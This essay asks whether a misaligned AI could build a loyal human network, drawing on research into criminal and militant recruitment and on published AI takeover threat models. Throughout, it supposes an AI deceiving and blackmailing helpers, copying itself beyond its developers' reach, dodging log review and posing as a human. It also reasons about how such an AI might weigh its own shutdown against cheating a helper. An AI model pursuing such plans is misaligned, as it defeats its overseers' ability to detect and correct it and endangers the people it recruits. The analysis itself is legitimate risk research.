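# Could a misaligned AI build a loyal human network? What research on criminal recruitment suggests

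## Why an AI might need people, and what it would have to trust them with

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be hostile. The essay *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* argues that such a system would probably cooperate with people or keep out of their way. Other writers on AI risk expect worse, and some of them have set out threat models, which specify who would do the harm, by what steps, and what each step requires. In many of these models, the AI runs in a data centre and a person helps it with something that has to be done elsewhere, such as in a warehouse, a bank or a ministry.

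Discussions of misaligned AI often don't explain why a person would help one and keep quiet afterwards. People who break the law together face much the same problem, because they need partners and any partner may be working for the police. Researchers have studied how criminals and militants cope with this, and their findings offer a way to estimate how much needing human help would limit a misaligned AI.

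### What software lacks

An AI would most obviously need people for physical work. Software already drives taxis and runs factory machines, but people still do a great deal of this work. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research organisation for robot safety, overstate the dependence when they write that digital intelligence acts on the physical world "only through human hands". *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the research organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems and their robots could keep themselves running, and growing in number, if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a one in ten chance within twenty. Lee points to the human hand's many touch sensors and the body's ability to work for decades without factory repairs. Cotra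 thinks robots' brains have limited them more than their bodies have, and she expects the brains to improve fast.

Cotra and Lee also discuss a halfway stage, in which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI tells them. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take at least millions, because the remaining tasks are scattered across the world. If the AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be there. He also doubts that people would put up with being directed this way. The difference between the estimates matters because an AI might pick a few thousand helpers with some care, but tens of millions would be a labour force that nobody could keep secret, whatever its members believed they were working for.

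Software also has no legal identity. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the AI-risk researcher Carl Shulman, Patel objects that even an AI with stolen money needs a physical person to open a bank account. An AI would also need a person for much else that requires a signature and a passport, and to enter guarded places, such as a server room that opens to a technician's badge. It lacks authority too, since soldiers and office staff obey even a flawlessly drafted order only if it seems to come from someone entitled to give it. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly observes that an agent able to hire people can buy "physical presence, identity-dependent access, or social influence".

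These needs call for different amounts of trust. Moving a box takes an hour, and the mover can then forget about it. A bank account is useful only as long as its owner keeps it open. Authority requires the most trust, since an official who uses it for an AI has to keep doing so around colleagues who may ask why.

### Three grades of involvement

An unwitting helper does a task for the AI without knowing what it serves. Think of a courier who collects a parcel from a locker and leaves it at an office. She knows two addresses, the time, the fee and the name on the account that booked her. She has no reason to go to the police, but no reason to hide anything from them either, and if they call she will tell them all of it. What protects the sender is that all of it is very little. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which considers how an AI agent might commit crimes through people it hires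 for single tasks, compares the arrangement to a heist film, where the planner alone may know the whole plan and the others learn only what their part requires. (In the films, it adds, the original plan almost always fails.)

A hired stranger suspects or knows that the task is illicit and does it for money, with no loyalty to whoever is paying. A student might open a bank account in his own name, for example, and sell the card to someone he met online. He may know nothing of the larger purpose, but he knows that something is wrong, and he has messages, payment records and perhaps a description of the next task. He was paid only for the task, not for his silence. Unlike the courier, he also has a motive to use what he knows, because if the police arrest him, he can offer it in return for a lighter sentence.

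A loyal accomplice knows the aim, keeps the secret and goes on helping even when doing so could harm them. An example is the bookkeeper of a family firm who keeps a second set of accounts for years and lies to the auditors even when prison is a real prospect. She could reveal the whole scheme, including the names of those involved. She is also the only one of the three who can use her own judgment to help the scheme, because she knows what it is for. If the auditors turn up a week early, she knows what to hide, while the courier would not.

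People can move from one grade to another, sometimes in ways the AI would not want. A courier who opens the parcel may become a hired stranger who wants more money, or a witness. A person can also fall between grades. If he is devoted to a cause the AI has invented, believing that he serves a government or a political movement, he keeps secrets as well as any accomplice. But he is an unwitting helper because he does not know the real aim, and his devotion lasts only as long as he believes the cover story.

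### A problem with two sides

Before asking anyone to help it knowingly, the AI has to judge whether that person will report it. The person may be honest, frightened, or already an informant, or may be a researcher playing a part in a test that the AI's developers set up.

The person also has to judge whether the AI will keep its word. If it promises a reward for after it succeeds, no court will enforce that promise, and by then it may have no further use for the person. An AI that wants a limited bargain would make much the same initial offer as one that wants everything. The offer could also come from a police officer or swindler posing as a misaligned AI, or from a company running a safety test to see how people respond.

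The more each side could lose relative to what it could gain, the more confidence it needs in the other. Suppose a person would lose ten times as much by walking into a trap as they would gain by accepting a genuine offer. If q is the chance that the offer is genuine, accepting is worthwhile only if q is greater than 10 × (1 − q), which means q must be above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Similarly, if exposure would harm the AI 99 times as much as the person's help would benefit it, the approach makes sense only when the chance of a report is below 1 percent. Both ratios are invented to illustrate the relationship. A courier risks almost nothing and can reveal almost nothing, so neither side needs much confidence. A would-be accomplice risks far more and can reveal far more, so both sides need high confidence at the same time.

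Some evidence suggests that people start out wary of AIs. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports experiments in which participants cooperated less with autonomous agents than with other humans. This is weak evidence of how people would respond to an AI recruiting them for a crime, where the stakes are far higher. An AI could also avoid this distrust by posing as a human, though it would then have to maintain that lie as well as keep a secret.

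### What writers on AI risk have said about human allies

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity even if their abilities were no greater than those of capable humans. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumed about 10^30 operations to train the first human-level system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. The computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year. Humans could still switch off the servers, but Karnofsky argued that human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, and that the AIs' headquarters would look to the authorities like any other human property.

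Karnofsky suggests that AIs could gain human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. He also mentions unwitting people, who might help to build robots with hidden back doors. He says little else about recruitment, and does not discuss how an AI would choose whom to approach, what would happen if the first candidate called the police, or why anyone should believe the promises. His argument does not depend on human allies, however, because in another version the AIs stay on their owner's servers and fake the appearance of normal work.

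A later reply to Karnofsky finds a takeover plausible but doubts that it would happen the way he describes. It argues that rivalry between the United States and China would bring governments into the research, and that they would build hardened, isolated sites for it with their own power supplies. Such a site would already provide most of what the AIs would need from a headquarters. The people working there, who would have security clearances, would willingly shelter the AIs and cooperate with them out of fear of the rival state, so the AIs would not have to persuade or recruit them. They would know that they were helping an AI, but not that it was misaligned.

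Shulman's main scenario, in the interview with Patel, has the same feature. The AIs first take over the computers that are supposed to supervise them, and people then go on building data centres and robots, believing that all is well. Shulman does allow that an AI could contact strangers electronically and hire them under false appearances, though he remarks that stolen money would not build a nation-scale military. He discusses trust directly only when he imagines an AI bargaining openly with a government that has fallen behind in technology. He grants that there would be "trust issues" and suggests that the AI could hand over some things whose value the government can verify at once. That would help with the government's doubts about whether the AI would deliver, but not with the AI's doubts about the government, which could take the technology and then warn everyone else. Shulman also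 notes that an AI that makes its allies stronger needs fewer of them.

In their book on superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that AIs might at first pay people or blackmail them with stolen secrets, and later work through machines, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Their scenario doesn't involve loyalty, but a smaller body of speculation considers people who would knowingly side with an AI because they share its goal or have come to love it as a companion. In this second scenario, the AI finds its supporters through years of intimate conversation, which at least explains how it would choose them. The evidence for it consists of anecdotes about attachment to chatbots.

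These scenarios rely mostly on people who are deceived or paid, and much less on people who are loyal. Computer-security specialists have given more attention to the difficulty of finding accomplices. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) notes that their threat models assumed slow recruitment through dark-web forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts. Online marketplaces where AI agents can hire people have begun to weaken that assumption, but they only make it easier to find someone, not to keep that person from talking.

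### Why compare an AI with criminals?

Law-abiding businesses that deal with strangers can rely on contracts, courts and public reputations. Diego Gambetta's *Codes of the underworld*, a study of how criminals communicate, starts from the fact that criminals cannot advertise freely or turn to formal institutions to settle disputes or certify quality. They have to decide whom to trust, and get others to trust them, without alerting rivals or the police. A misaligned AI looking for people to knowingly help it would be in the same position.

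Their partners also have strong reasons to betray them. The sociologist Paolo Campana, in the RCMP's *A matter of mistrust*, an article for the magazine of the Canadian federal police, describes an underworld in which thieves rob each other and mobsters turn state's witness. Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent, spent six years inside the Bonanno crime family in New York under a false name. Even so, criminal groups exist, and some of them run trade across continents. They must have found partial solutions, and because the police tapped their telephones and courts heard their members testify, some of those solutions are on record. (The record favours groups that the police caught, a bias that makes secrecy look harder than it is.)

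Campana describes two of the solutions, and neither carries over easily to an AI. One is violence, which punishes traitors and also binds partners together. A man is less likely to defect if his associate knows about his past violence, because the associate can report him. The other is kinship. A relative may have a stake in the group's success, and the group knows where the relative's family lives. During the Sicilian mafia war of 1982–84, killers murdered eight relatives of the mafioso Tommaso Buscetta, none of whom had a role in the mafia, and more died after he began to testify.

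An AI has no body, so it cannot physically hurt anyone without a machine or another helper. It also cannot go to prison, so a partner who knows of its crimes cannot use that threat against it. It has no relatives to offer as hostages for its own good behaviour. It might learn a great deal about a helper's family, but that would give it leverage over the helper without giving the helper any over it. The helper does have one strong threat, since reporting the AI to its developers could lead them to shut it down or retrain it.

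An AI may have another advantage over a gang, because it can run many copies of itself, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect to coordinate towards a single goal. A gang needs people it can trust as planners, treasurers and lookouts. An AI could fill many of those posts with copies and use humans only for peripheral tasks, provided that the copies cooperate. Some writers on AI risk question whether even near-identical systems would do so. The copies may also share a weakness, because people who catch one have grounds to suspect the rest.

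The other difference is that conversation takes an AI almost no effort. It can write patiently to thousands of people, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that language-based agents can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy without any demonstrated competence. Such talk may well win people over, but it is weak evidence of good faith to anyone who knows its source, because six hundred careful words show effort when they come from a stranger but not when they come from a language model. Criminals who distrust talk look instead for costly signals, which are acts or traits that an impostor would find too hard to fake.

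## Costly signals and shared secrets: the theory and its laboratory test

For a sign of trustworthiness to work, a genuine recruit must gain more from acceptance than he loses by giving the sign, or he won't give it. A mimic, someone who imitates the signs of a trustworthy recruit, must lose more by giving it than he would gain from acceptance. *Cooperating to show that you care*, a paper on helping and signalling, explains that the two may differ either in what they lose or in what they gain. A strong fighter risks less by picking fights than a weak one because he gets hurt less often. A hungry chick and a full one may put the same effort into begging, but the hungry one benefits more from the food.

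### Slang, prison and tattoos

Suppose that a place in a gang is worth 100 to a real thief and 80 to an undercover officer who wants to arrest its members. (These numbers are invented, and the units don't matter.) The gang first looks for the right slang and clothes. On the same scale, the effort this takes is 1 for the thief, who already talks and dresses that way, and 5 for the officer, who has to study. Because 5 is still far below 80, the officer makes the effort, and both men turn up talking and dressing like thieves. If ten in a hundred candidates were officers before this test, ten in a hundred of those who pass it are officers.

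Now suppose the gang asks for a prison record. The thief served two years long ago, and it costs him perhaps 2 to find an old cellmate who will vouch for him. The officer would have to serve the time, at a cost of, say, 300, so he stays away, and everyone who can show the record is a thief. A sign that cost both men 90 would also work, because 90 is less than the 100 the thief would gain but more than the 80 the officer would gain.

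Gambetta's examples in *Codes of the underworld* fit this arithmetic. In a passage that *Criminal ISO other criminals* reprints, Pistone writes that on the street "everybody is suspicious of everybody else until you prove yourself". A professional thief says that language proves little, since some people in the underworld are informers and some outsiders learn to talk like insiders. Time in prison is better evidence because third parties can confirm it, and many criminal organisations require it of new members, according to Duck of Minerva's *Book Review* (2010). Criminals also look for each other in places that law-abiding people avoid. Incompetence can also be a credential, because a man who couldn't earn a living any other way has good reason to stay loyal to his boss.

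Signs can become less informative as more people adopt them. Reason's *Reading People's Faces*, another review of the book, observes that large tattoos lost much of their meaning once ordinary teenagers began to get them. A tattooed eyelid is still a credible sign because it is painful to remove and closes off most honest careers.

The thief in the example did not go to prison to impress anyone, and he served his sentence long before mentioning it. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* describes a synthesis in which Számadó, Penn and Zachar argue that a signal can cost an honest sender nothing, provided that faking it would leave a dishonest sender worse off. Mimics thrive when both kinds of sender face the same trade-off. The three researchers reject biologists' earlier argument that signals are honest because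 they are wasteful, as a peacock's tail seems to be.

A related experiment suggests that people recognise the value of unplanned signs. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) had students divide money with someone else, either generously or meanly, before a second game in which others decided whether to trust them. Only some students knew in advance that the first choice might matter later. A generous choice won more trust when the student had not known this and could not lie about the choice. Mean students who had the chance to lie did so, and then betrayed the people who trusted them.

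A mimic who values membership enough will still accept a high cost. If the officer's superiors want the gang's boss so badly that a place in the gang is worth 400 to them, a cost of 300 no longer keeps him out. A demand that recruits commit a crime can also fail, because the police let undercover agents commit some crimes to maintain their cover, as *Undercover operation* explains. The demand excludes only officers whose superiors would not allow the crime.

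*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) treats mimicry as a game in which the amount of mimicry depends on how hard the targets look for it, and how hard they look depends on the amount of mimicry. Suppose that an officer who gets into a gang does it 200 times as much harm as the effort of checking one candidate, and that a check exposes half of all officers. Checking an officer then prevents, on average, 100 times as much harm as the check itself causes, so checking is worthwhile only if more than one candidate in a hundred is an officer. If the share is higher, the gang checks everyone and the police stop sending officers. If it is lower, the gang grows careless and the police start again, so the share settles at about one in a hundred.

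The value that the police place on getting in isn't part of this calculation, so if it rises, the gang has to check more often but the share of officers stays the same. The paper's general result is that the rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, and can be quite low even when the stakes are enormous, as long as the checks are moderately accurate.

### Why willing partners make bad ones

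Gambetta's villain's paradox is that the people most willing to join in a crime may also be the most likely to cheat their partners. A prison record, for example, shows that a man is a criminal, but not that he will share the loot. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain’s dilemma*, tested the paradox on 378 students in Rome.

Each student first rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results. Higher reports earned more money, so a run of high numbers suggested lying. The students then played 30 rounds in groups of six. In each round a student could stay out and take 2 units of money, or try to find a partner and roll again. The second partner saw the first partner's report before making their own. If the numbers matched, each partner earned that amount. If the second number was exactly one lower, the second partner took both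 amounts and the first got nothing. Two liars who both reported 6 would earn 6 each at the experimenters' expense, but the second could report 5 instead and take 11. Two honest partners would earn only 1.07 each on average, so entering made sense only for students who expected to cheat.

Partners matched on 6 in 39 percent of their encounters when everyone could see what the others in the group had reported in the previous round, compared with 9 to 12 percent when they knew only their current partner's last report. The second partner still betrayed the first by undercutting them in 31 percent of encounters with public information, and in 37 to 39 percent without it.

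Students who had reported higher numbers when alone were more likely to betray a partner. Each extra point in a student's average report was associated with a rise of about 5.6 percentage points in undercutting. But lying when alone did not predict who would enter the joint game. A recruiter who sought out known cheats in this laboratory would therefore have got recruits who were more likely to betray a partner and no more willing to join.

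### Schelling's prisoner

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner but fears that the man will inform on him. The prisoner would promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2019) takes up Schelling's solution. If the prisoner has committed an act that would open him to blackmail, he can confess it. If he hasn't, "he might commit one in the presence of his captor". Either way, the kidnapper can now ruin him if he talks, which makes his promise believable and allows the kidnapper to release him.

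The secret works as a hostage. Hostages are an old way to guarantee a promise, and the RCMP article notes that a member of parliament still spends the monarch's annual speech as a ceremonial prisoner in Buckingham Palace. Secrets have some advantages over people. They are easy to hide and move, and most wrongdoers have more of them than they have relatives. The police or an angry spouse will also do the punishing, so neither partner has to be violent. (The shared violence that Campana describes among mobsters binds them in a similar way.)

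Gambetta and Przepiorka give two conditions for this to work. The authorities must be likely to punish an offence once they hear of it, and unlikely to discover it by themselves. A thief can't use evidence of a robbery as a pledge if the police will soon solve the case anyway. Noel Biderman, who ran Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, advised customers to choose someone taking the same level of risk and called the result "mutually assured destruction". Hackers later published the subscribers' details, which made a partner's silence worth much less.

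The exchange can also be one-sided. Some criminal and political organisations ask a newcomer to confess to a crime or commit one, and Skull and Bones, a student society at Yale, demands an embarrassing secret. The group can then ruin the newcomer, who has no such power over the group, so he needs a large reward to accept such a large risk.

### The venture game

Gambetta and Przepiorka turned the two-sided version into a game. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to stay out or to trust the other. If either stays out, both receive €4.50. If both trust, a coin toss puts one of them in charge of the loot. That player can either share it, giving each of them €6.50, or keep €8.50 and leave the other with a loss of €1.

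If both players mean to run, each expects 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.75. Staying out pays 4.50, so they stay out, although both would have done better by sharing. A player who means to share expects even less against a partner who means to run, 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.75.

Let p be the proportion of partners who would share. For a player who means to share, entering is worth 2.75 + 3.75p, which exceeds 4.50 only if p is above 47 percent. For a player who means to run, it is worth 3.75 + 3.75p, which exceeds 4.50 if p is above 20 percent. When p is between 20 and 47 percent, a cheat will therefore join a venture that an honest player would avoid.

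Schelling's idea adds two steps. Before the game, the players can show each other evidence of past misdeeds. Afterwards, each can denounce a partner who showed such evidence, which costs the partner €4 and the denouncer €0.50. Denunciation cuts the payoff from running from €8.50 to €4.50, below the €6.50 from sharing, so a player who expects to be denounced for running will share.

But a purely selfish player would not carry out the threat. A cheated player has already lost €1, and carrying it out would cost another 50 cents and bring nothing but revenge. A purely selfish partner would know this. Gambetta and Przepiorka used a computer to search for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies such that neither player could gain by changing only their own. The search found 269, and both players trust each other in only four of them. All four depend on a threat that a selfish player would not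 carry out.

Spite can make the threat believable. If v is the chance that a cheated partner takes revenge, sharing beats running when 6.5 > 8.5 − 4v, that is, when v is above one half. Less spite would be needed if the penalty were heavier. If denunciation cost the cheat €40, a one-in-twenty chance of revenge would remove the temptation.

### Hawks and doves in Bologna

In the experiment, 186 students in Bologna first played eight rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. The 94 who chose to run at least three times received the label "hawk", which from then on served as compromising information about them. The other 92 became "doves", although some of them had mostly stayed out and shown little generosity.

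Some students then played on with the penalty and others without it. For nine rounds the computer showed both players' labels automatically, and for another nine each student chose whether to reveal theirs, which made four conditions in all. Only a hawk whose label the partner had seen could suffer the penalty. When two exposed hawks had trusted each other and were offered the chance to inflict it, each could also answer "no unless my partner chooses yes", so that neither could penalize the other without being penalized too.

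The percentages below come from the regression tables that Gambetta and Przepiorka published with the article.

| Condition | Choices to trust and share when two known hawks met | The same when two known doves met | Hawks' choices to reveal their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels automatic, no penalty | 23% | 63% | – |
| Labels automatic, penalty | 39% | 79% | – |
| Labels by choice, no penalty | 10% | 63% | 44% |
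| Labels by choice, penalty | 67% | 75% | 22% |

The last row contains the main finding. When two hawks each chose to let the other denounce them, they cooperated about as often as doves. Without the penalty, hawks who had revealed themselves mostly tried to rob each other. Loyalty to fellow hawks doesn't explain the change, because the labels alone did not make hawks more cooperative.

That 67 percent is based on very few decisions. If hawks revealed themselves in 22 percent of cases, two hawks who met would both do so only about one time in twenty, and the margins of error are wide. The difference from the doves was not statistically significant, but with so little data, a sizeable difference could easily have gone undetected. Hawks also chose whether to reveal themselves, so those who did may have been the shrewdest students in the experiment.

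The effect is smaller with automatic labels, which avoid that problem. Cooperation between hawks rose from 23 to 39 percent with the penalty, still well below the rate between doves. Cooperation between doves also rose by 16 points, although the penalty could not apply to them. Different students played with and without the penalty, so some of the hawks' increase may be due to differences between the groups.

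Most hawks hid their label. Gambetta and Przepiorka had predicted that hawks would reveal themselves more often when the penalty made it useful, but they did so half as often. They conclude that most of the hawks were "unsophisticated opportunists", who followed the ordinary instinct to hide a misdeed even though their partners assumed the worst of anyone who stayed silent. The hawks may also have had a better reason to hide, since a hawk who revealed himself might be facing a dove, who could punish him and had nothing to fear in return.

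A laboratory experiment with students can show that the mechanism is possible, but not how often real criminals use it. The payoffs were known, the computer matched the players at random, and removing the penalty eliminated most of the cooperation between hawks. However, pressing a button reliably cost the other student €4, whereas a real denunciation may have no effect or may lead the police to investigate the denouncer. The students also never had to commit an offence to create the bond, whereas Schelling's prisoner might.

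### When the partner can earn a pardon

Gambetta and Przepiorka name several things that can prevent or break the bond. Nobody wants to disclose first, because the other may offer no secret in return. Partners cannot easily be sure that no copies of the evidence remain after the deal. The method is useless with partners whom the authorities cannot reach, or who live under rival authorities. Calabrian mafiosi and Colombian cocaine traffickers, for example, sent each other hostages instead. The police may also arrest one partner and offer him a reduced penalty for incriminating the others.

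Economists have tested leniency on cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) had 256 students in Rome play in pairs as rival firms. Each firm earned 100 a round if they competed and 180 if both charged the price that maximized their joint profit, but a firm that secretly undercut that price could earn 296. Any pair that discussed prices risked a fine. In some sessions, if only one firm reported the cartel, it paid nothing and its partner paid the full fine. Students could report in secret immediately after undercutting, before their partner learned of either action.

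Bigoni and colleagues measure the trust a cartel needs by the lowest chance of a partner's loyalty that makes keeping the agreement worthwhile. If the fine is 1,000 and the authorities never discover a cartel by themselves, Bigoni and colleagues' formula and payoffs give a required chance of about 31 percent without leniency and 66 percent with it for a cartel at the best joint price. Leniency raises the required chance because a traitor will also report the cartel, so the betrayed partner loses the sale and pays the fine.

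The students behaved much as this predicts. With that fine and no chance of independent discovery, leniency lowered the share of decisions to form a cartel by 25.8 percentage points. All the students who undercut their partner under leniency also reported in secret, while hardly anyone reported without leniency. Raising the chance of discovery from zero to 2 percent had no clear further effect on decisions to form a cartel. Cutting the fine to 200 raised attempts by about nine percentage points, even though the experimenters also raised the chance of discovery to 10 percent. Fear of being reported by a partner thus deterred students more than fear of discovery by the authorities, but it depended on a heavy fine.

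The power to report can also hold a cartel together. With a fine of 200 and no leniency, students chose to form a cartel 59 percent of the time when they could report each other and 31.8 percent when they could not. They seem to have valued reporting as a way to punish cheating, even though the reporter paid the fine too. The penalty did something similar for the hawks in Bologna.

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), a companion experiment, found that leniency deterred cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. When whistleblowers received a reward as well as leniency, students systematically reported cartels and prices fell to the competitive level. A partnership that forms despite leniency may therefore be harder to break than an average one, at least until someone offers a reward for betraying it.

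### What an AI could put at stake

All these experiments paired people with people, so we can only infer how their results apply to an AI. In theory, Schelling's method suits a misaligned AI better than violence or kinship does, because it needs only a secret and somebody who would act on it. The AI has such a secret, since a helper could report it to its developers. A helper with proof would therefore have real leverage over the AI. Suppose the AI would lose twenty times as much from a shutdown as it could gain by cheating the helper. If there were more than a 5 percent chance that the helper would report the AI and the developers would shut it down, the AI would lose more than it gained by cheating, on average.

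However, the helper may find it hard to prove what the AI did. Anyone can fake a transcript, so developers might ignore one unless they could check it against their own logs. But if they read those logs closely, they might catch the AI without the helper's report, and the helper would then have nothing to threaten it with. The bond would be strongest at a company that stores all its logs, reads few of them and takes reports seriously.

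A helper's threat to denounce the AI would be weakest if the AI had copied itself to computers outside its developers' control. Such an AI would resemble the partners whom no authority can reach. Denouncing it might still hinder it, for example by prompting a search, but the helper could no longer count on that.

Promises of a reward after the AI takes power have a worse problem, because a successful takeover would remove the penalty for breaking them. In the venture game, the penalty is still available when the winner of the coin toss decides whether to share. After a takeover, there would be nobody left to report the AI to, so cheating would again bring 8.5, compared with 6.5 for sharing. A helper who thought this through would see that he would lose his hold over the AI just when he needed it, and would stay out.

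A recruit might instead rely on the AI's weakness, as a mafia boss relies on a man with no other prospects, because an AI that could not manage without him would have good reason to treat him well. This reason would also fade, since the AI's success would bring it other helpers or machines. The AI could avoid large promises by paying for each task in advance. That would be enough to hire a stranger, but it would give him no reason to stay once the work became dangerous.

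An AI might also keep its word because it valued doing so, much as some doves shared the loot without any threat. The helper would need evidence of that, and honest conduct in ordinary use is weak evidence because a patient deceiver would behave the same way.

### Who gains by reporting first

If both the person and the AI considered reporting the other, the person would usually be in a better position. Prosecutors can offer him a lighter sentence, and he would have something unusual to offer in return. An AI that confessed first would depend on its developers' mercy and could not take them to court if they showed none.

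The AI could denounce the helper without revealing itself, which would be a serious threat if he had committed crimes at its request. But once arrested, he would have every reason to explain who had asked him. The AI would therefore harm itself by carrying out its threat, like the hawks in Bologna, and perhaps much more so. Either partner in the cartel experiments could gain by reporting, but here mainly the helper could, so the AI would have to trust him more than he trusted it.

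The imbalance is greatest at first contact. Someone who has only received a strange proposal has committed no crime and doesn't need leniency to report it. The AI could have a hold over him only if it already knew a secret of his, which is conceivable if he had confided in it as a chatbot. This would be a one-sided version of the exchange and would not show that the AI would treat him well. He would have reason to comply but also to want the AI gone, and with each new demand he might prefer to let the secret come out.

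The cartel results suggest that promising immunity to people who report an AI's approaches would increase the trust the AI needed, and that a reward might increase it further. But leniency had the most effect where the penalty was heavy. A helper who expected no punishment would not need immunity and would have little reason to fear that someone else would report first.

### Whether anyone could tell it from a fraud

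A candidate would first have to believe that he was dealing with a misaligned AI. A swindler, a police officer or a developer running a test could easily talk like one, so talk fails as a signal in the same way as the thief's slang.

A large payment in advance might rule out a swindler, who could not expect to recover it, but the police and the developer could treat it as an expense. An extraordinary technical feat would also rule out most swindlers, but not a developer, who can test people with the same model, and it would show ability rather than good faith. A serious crime would be harder for the police to imitate, since they are allowed to commit only some crimes, but other criminals could commit it. It would also be a poor way to reassure someone about his own safety.

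Handing over evidence against itself would be a poor way for a misaligned AI to prove that it is genuine, even though this kind of offer worked for Schelling's prisoner. A developer running a test could invent the same evidence at no risk, because the candidate would report it to the developer. The police could do the same with little risk. A genuine misaligned AI would risk everything by handing over the proof. The signal would therefore be riskier for the honest sender than for the mimic, which is the reverse of what the signalling condition requires.

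None of these signs rules out all three mimics. This should trouble a careful candidate, though a reckless or devoted one might accept much weaker evidence. An AI that posed as a human criminal would still have to fake a prison record or find a cellmate to vouch for it.

The AI would have similar trouble judging the person. It could look for things he had done before he knew anyone was watching, which would resemble the unplanned generosity that won the students' trust. But it would see most of this as text and files. Its developers could invent a person with years of emails, debts and grievances, which would take far less effort than sending an officer to live among thieves.

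In the earlier gang example, a check that exposed half of all officers kept their share at about one in a hundred. If the check exposed only one in twenty, their share would have to reach ten in a hundred before checking was worthwhile. An AI that faced mimics at that rate, and would lose everything by approaching one, might do better to approach nobody.

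## How mafias and militants choose their members

Recruiting was risky for al-Qaeda's branch in Saudi Arabia, which operated between 2002 and 2006, because the state was far stronger and any newcomer might have been working for the police. But the group could not fight without people, so its recruiters went looking for them. In *The recruiter's dilemma* (2013), Thomas Hegghammer argues that they wanted people who were willing to fight, loyal and careful, and that because nobody can see these qualities directly, they looked for signs that an infiltrator would find too hard to fake.

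### Al-Qaeda in Saudi Arabia

No recruiter left an account of his own work, so Hegghammer relied on indirect evidence. The group had published 52 magazine issues, 18 films and dozens of statements and religious treatises, and its biographies of dead members often described how they had joined. Saudi newspapers and television had also interviewed captured members. The biographies glorified their subjects and the interviews served a government campaign against the group, but Hegghammer thinks many of the stories are too odd and detailed to be pure invention. He listed 260 people named in these sources and chose the 69 most active and best known as his core sample. He had gathered the material for an earlier study of why people joined, so he is less likely to have chosen cases to suit his theory about recruiters.

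He divides recruitment into outreach and screening, and screening into a first evaluation, probing and costly induction. Outreach was mostly private. One of the group's ideologues toured small mosques in Riyadh in 2002, but stricter policing stopped this in October. After that, recruiters met most candidates at lectures in the homes of radical clerics, or at social evenings where veterans of the wars in Afghanistan, Bosnia and Chechnya told stories. Most guests did not belong to the group, and the police left these gatherings alone until the summer of 2003. Guests could bring friends, but an outsider was unlikely to wander in. An infiltrator would also have been outnumbered by people who might hurt him if they caught him lying.

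In the first evaluation, recruiters paid little attention to tribe, because the same tribes were well represented in the security services. Nationality mattered more. South Asians and non-Saudi Arabs made up about a quarter of the country's residents, but the list of 260 includes no South Asians and only 12 non-Saudi Arabs. Hegghammer attributes this partly to prejudice and partly to Saudis' backgrounds being easier to check. Recruits had to be pious, but so many Saudis were pious that this ruled out few people. Radical talk was no more useful for screening, since several preachers who had voiced extreme views in 2001 and 2002 went quiet when the violence began in 2003.

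The best sign of a good recruit was having fought abroad, which at least 38 of the 69 had done. These men had usually spent their savings on the journey, fallen behind in the job market and risked injury. Those who left after about 1993 also risked arrest when they came home. At least 14 of the 69 had been in prison, and the group accepted them even though the police knew their names.

Anyone could claim to have fought in Bosnia, so recruiters tested the claim by talking about the wars. A real veteran knew people and events that had never been in the news, and so few Saudis fought on most fronts that someone else could confirm a name. He knew the weapons used in the Afghan camps, which few other Saudis did because the country had no conscription and its forces used American arms. He also knew the camps' hymns, poems and war stories. An impostor could have learned some of this, but he had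 to get all of it right for a whole evening. The only way to learn it without going abroad was to spend a lot of time with veterans, who by then would have trusted him anyway.

A veteran could also vouch for someone who had not fought, especially if that person had a good excuse, such as his age. At least ten others drew the recruiters' attention by trying to get to Iraq, and at least three by planning or carrying out their own attacks.

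Those who passed went on to a risky induction. Some lent a car to a wanted man, hid him in the family home or stole for the group. Most recruits expected torture if the police caught them, so Hegghammer considers these acts fairly reliable signs of trustworthiness. The risk probably deterred half-hearted volunteers more than police agents, who had no reason to fear the police. From early 2003, recruits also lived full-time in camps and safe houses. The training was not physically hard, but it let trainers watch for emotional commitment, and men who cried during recitations were honoured with the title "weeper".

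### Why nobody joined over the internet

Hegghammer found no case of recruitment over the internet, although the group published a lot online. Its magazines printed the editors' email addresses, and its members took part in radical forums. When readers wrote in asking to join, the leaders apologised that they could not accept them and advised them to form their own cells. One man became so frustrated at finding no partners that he carried out an attack alone.

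Hegghammer's explanation is that a recruiter cannot easily verify online how hard a sign was for the sender to produce. A believer and a police officer can type the same words with the same effort. He rejects two other explanations, that the leaders preferred to meet people in person and that they feared electronic tracking, because the group used the internet for so much else.

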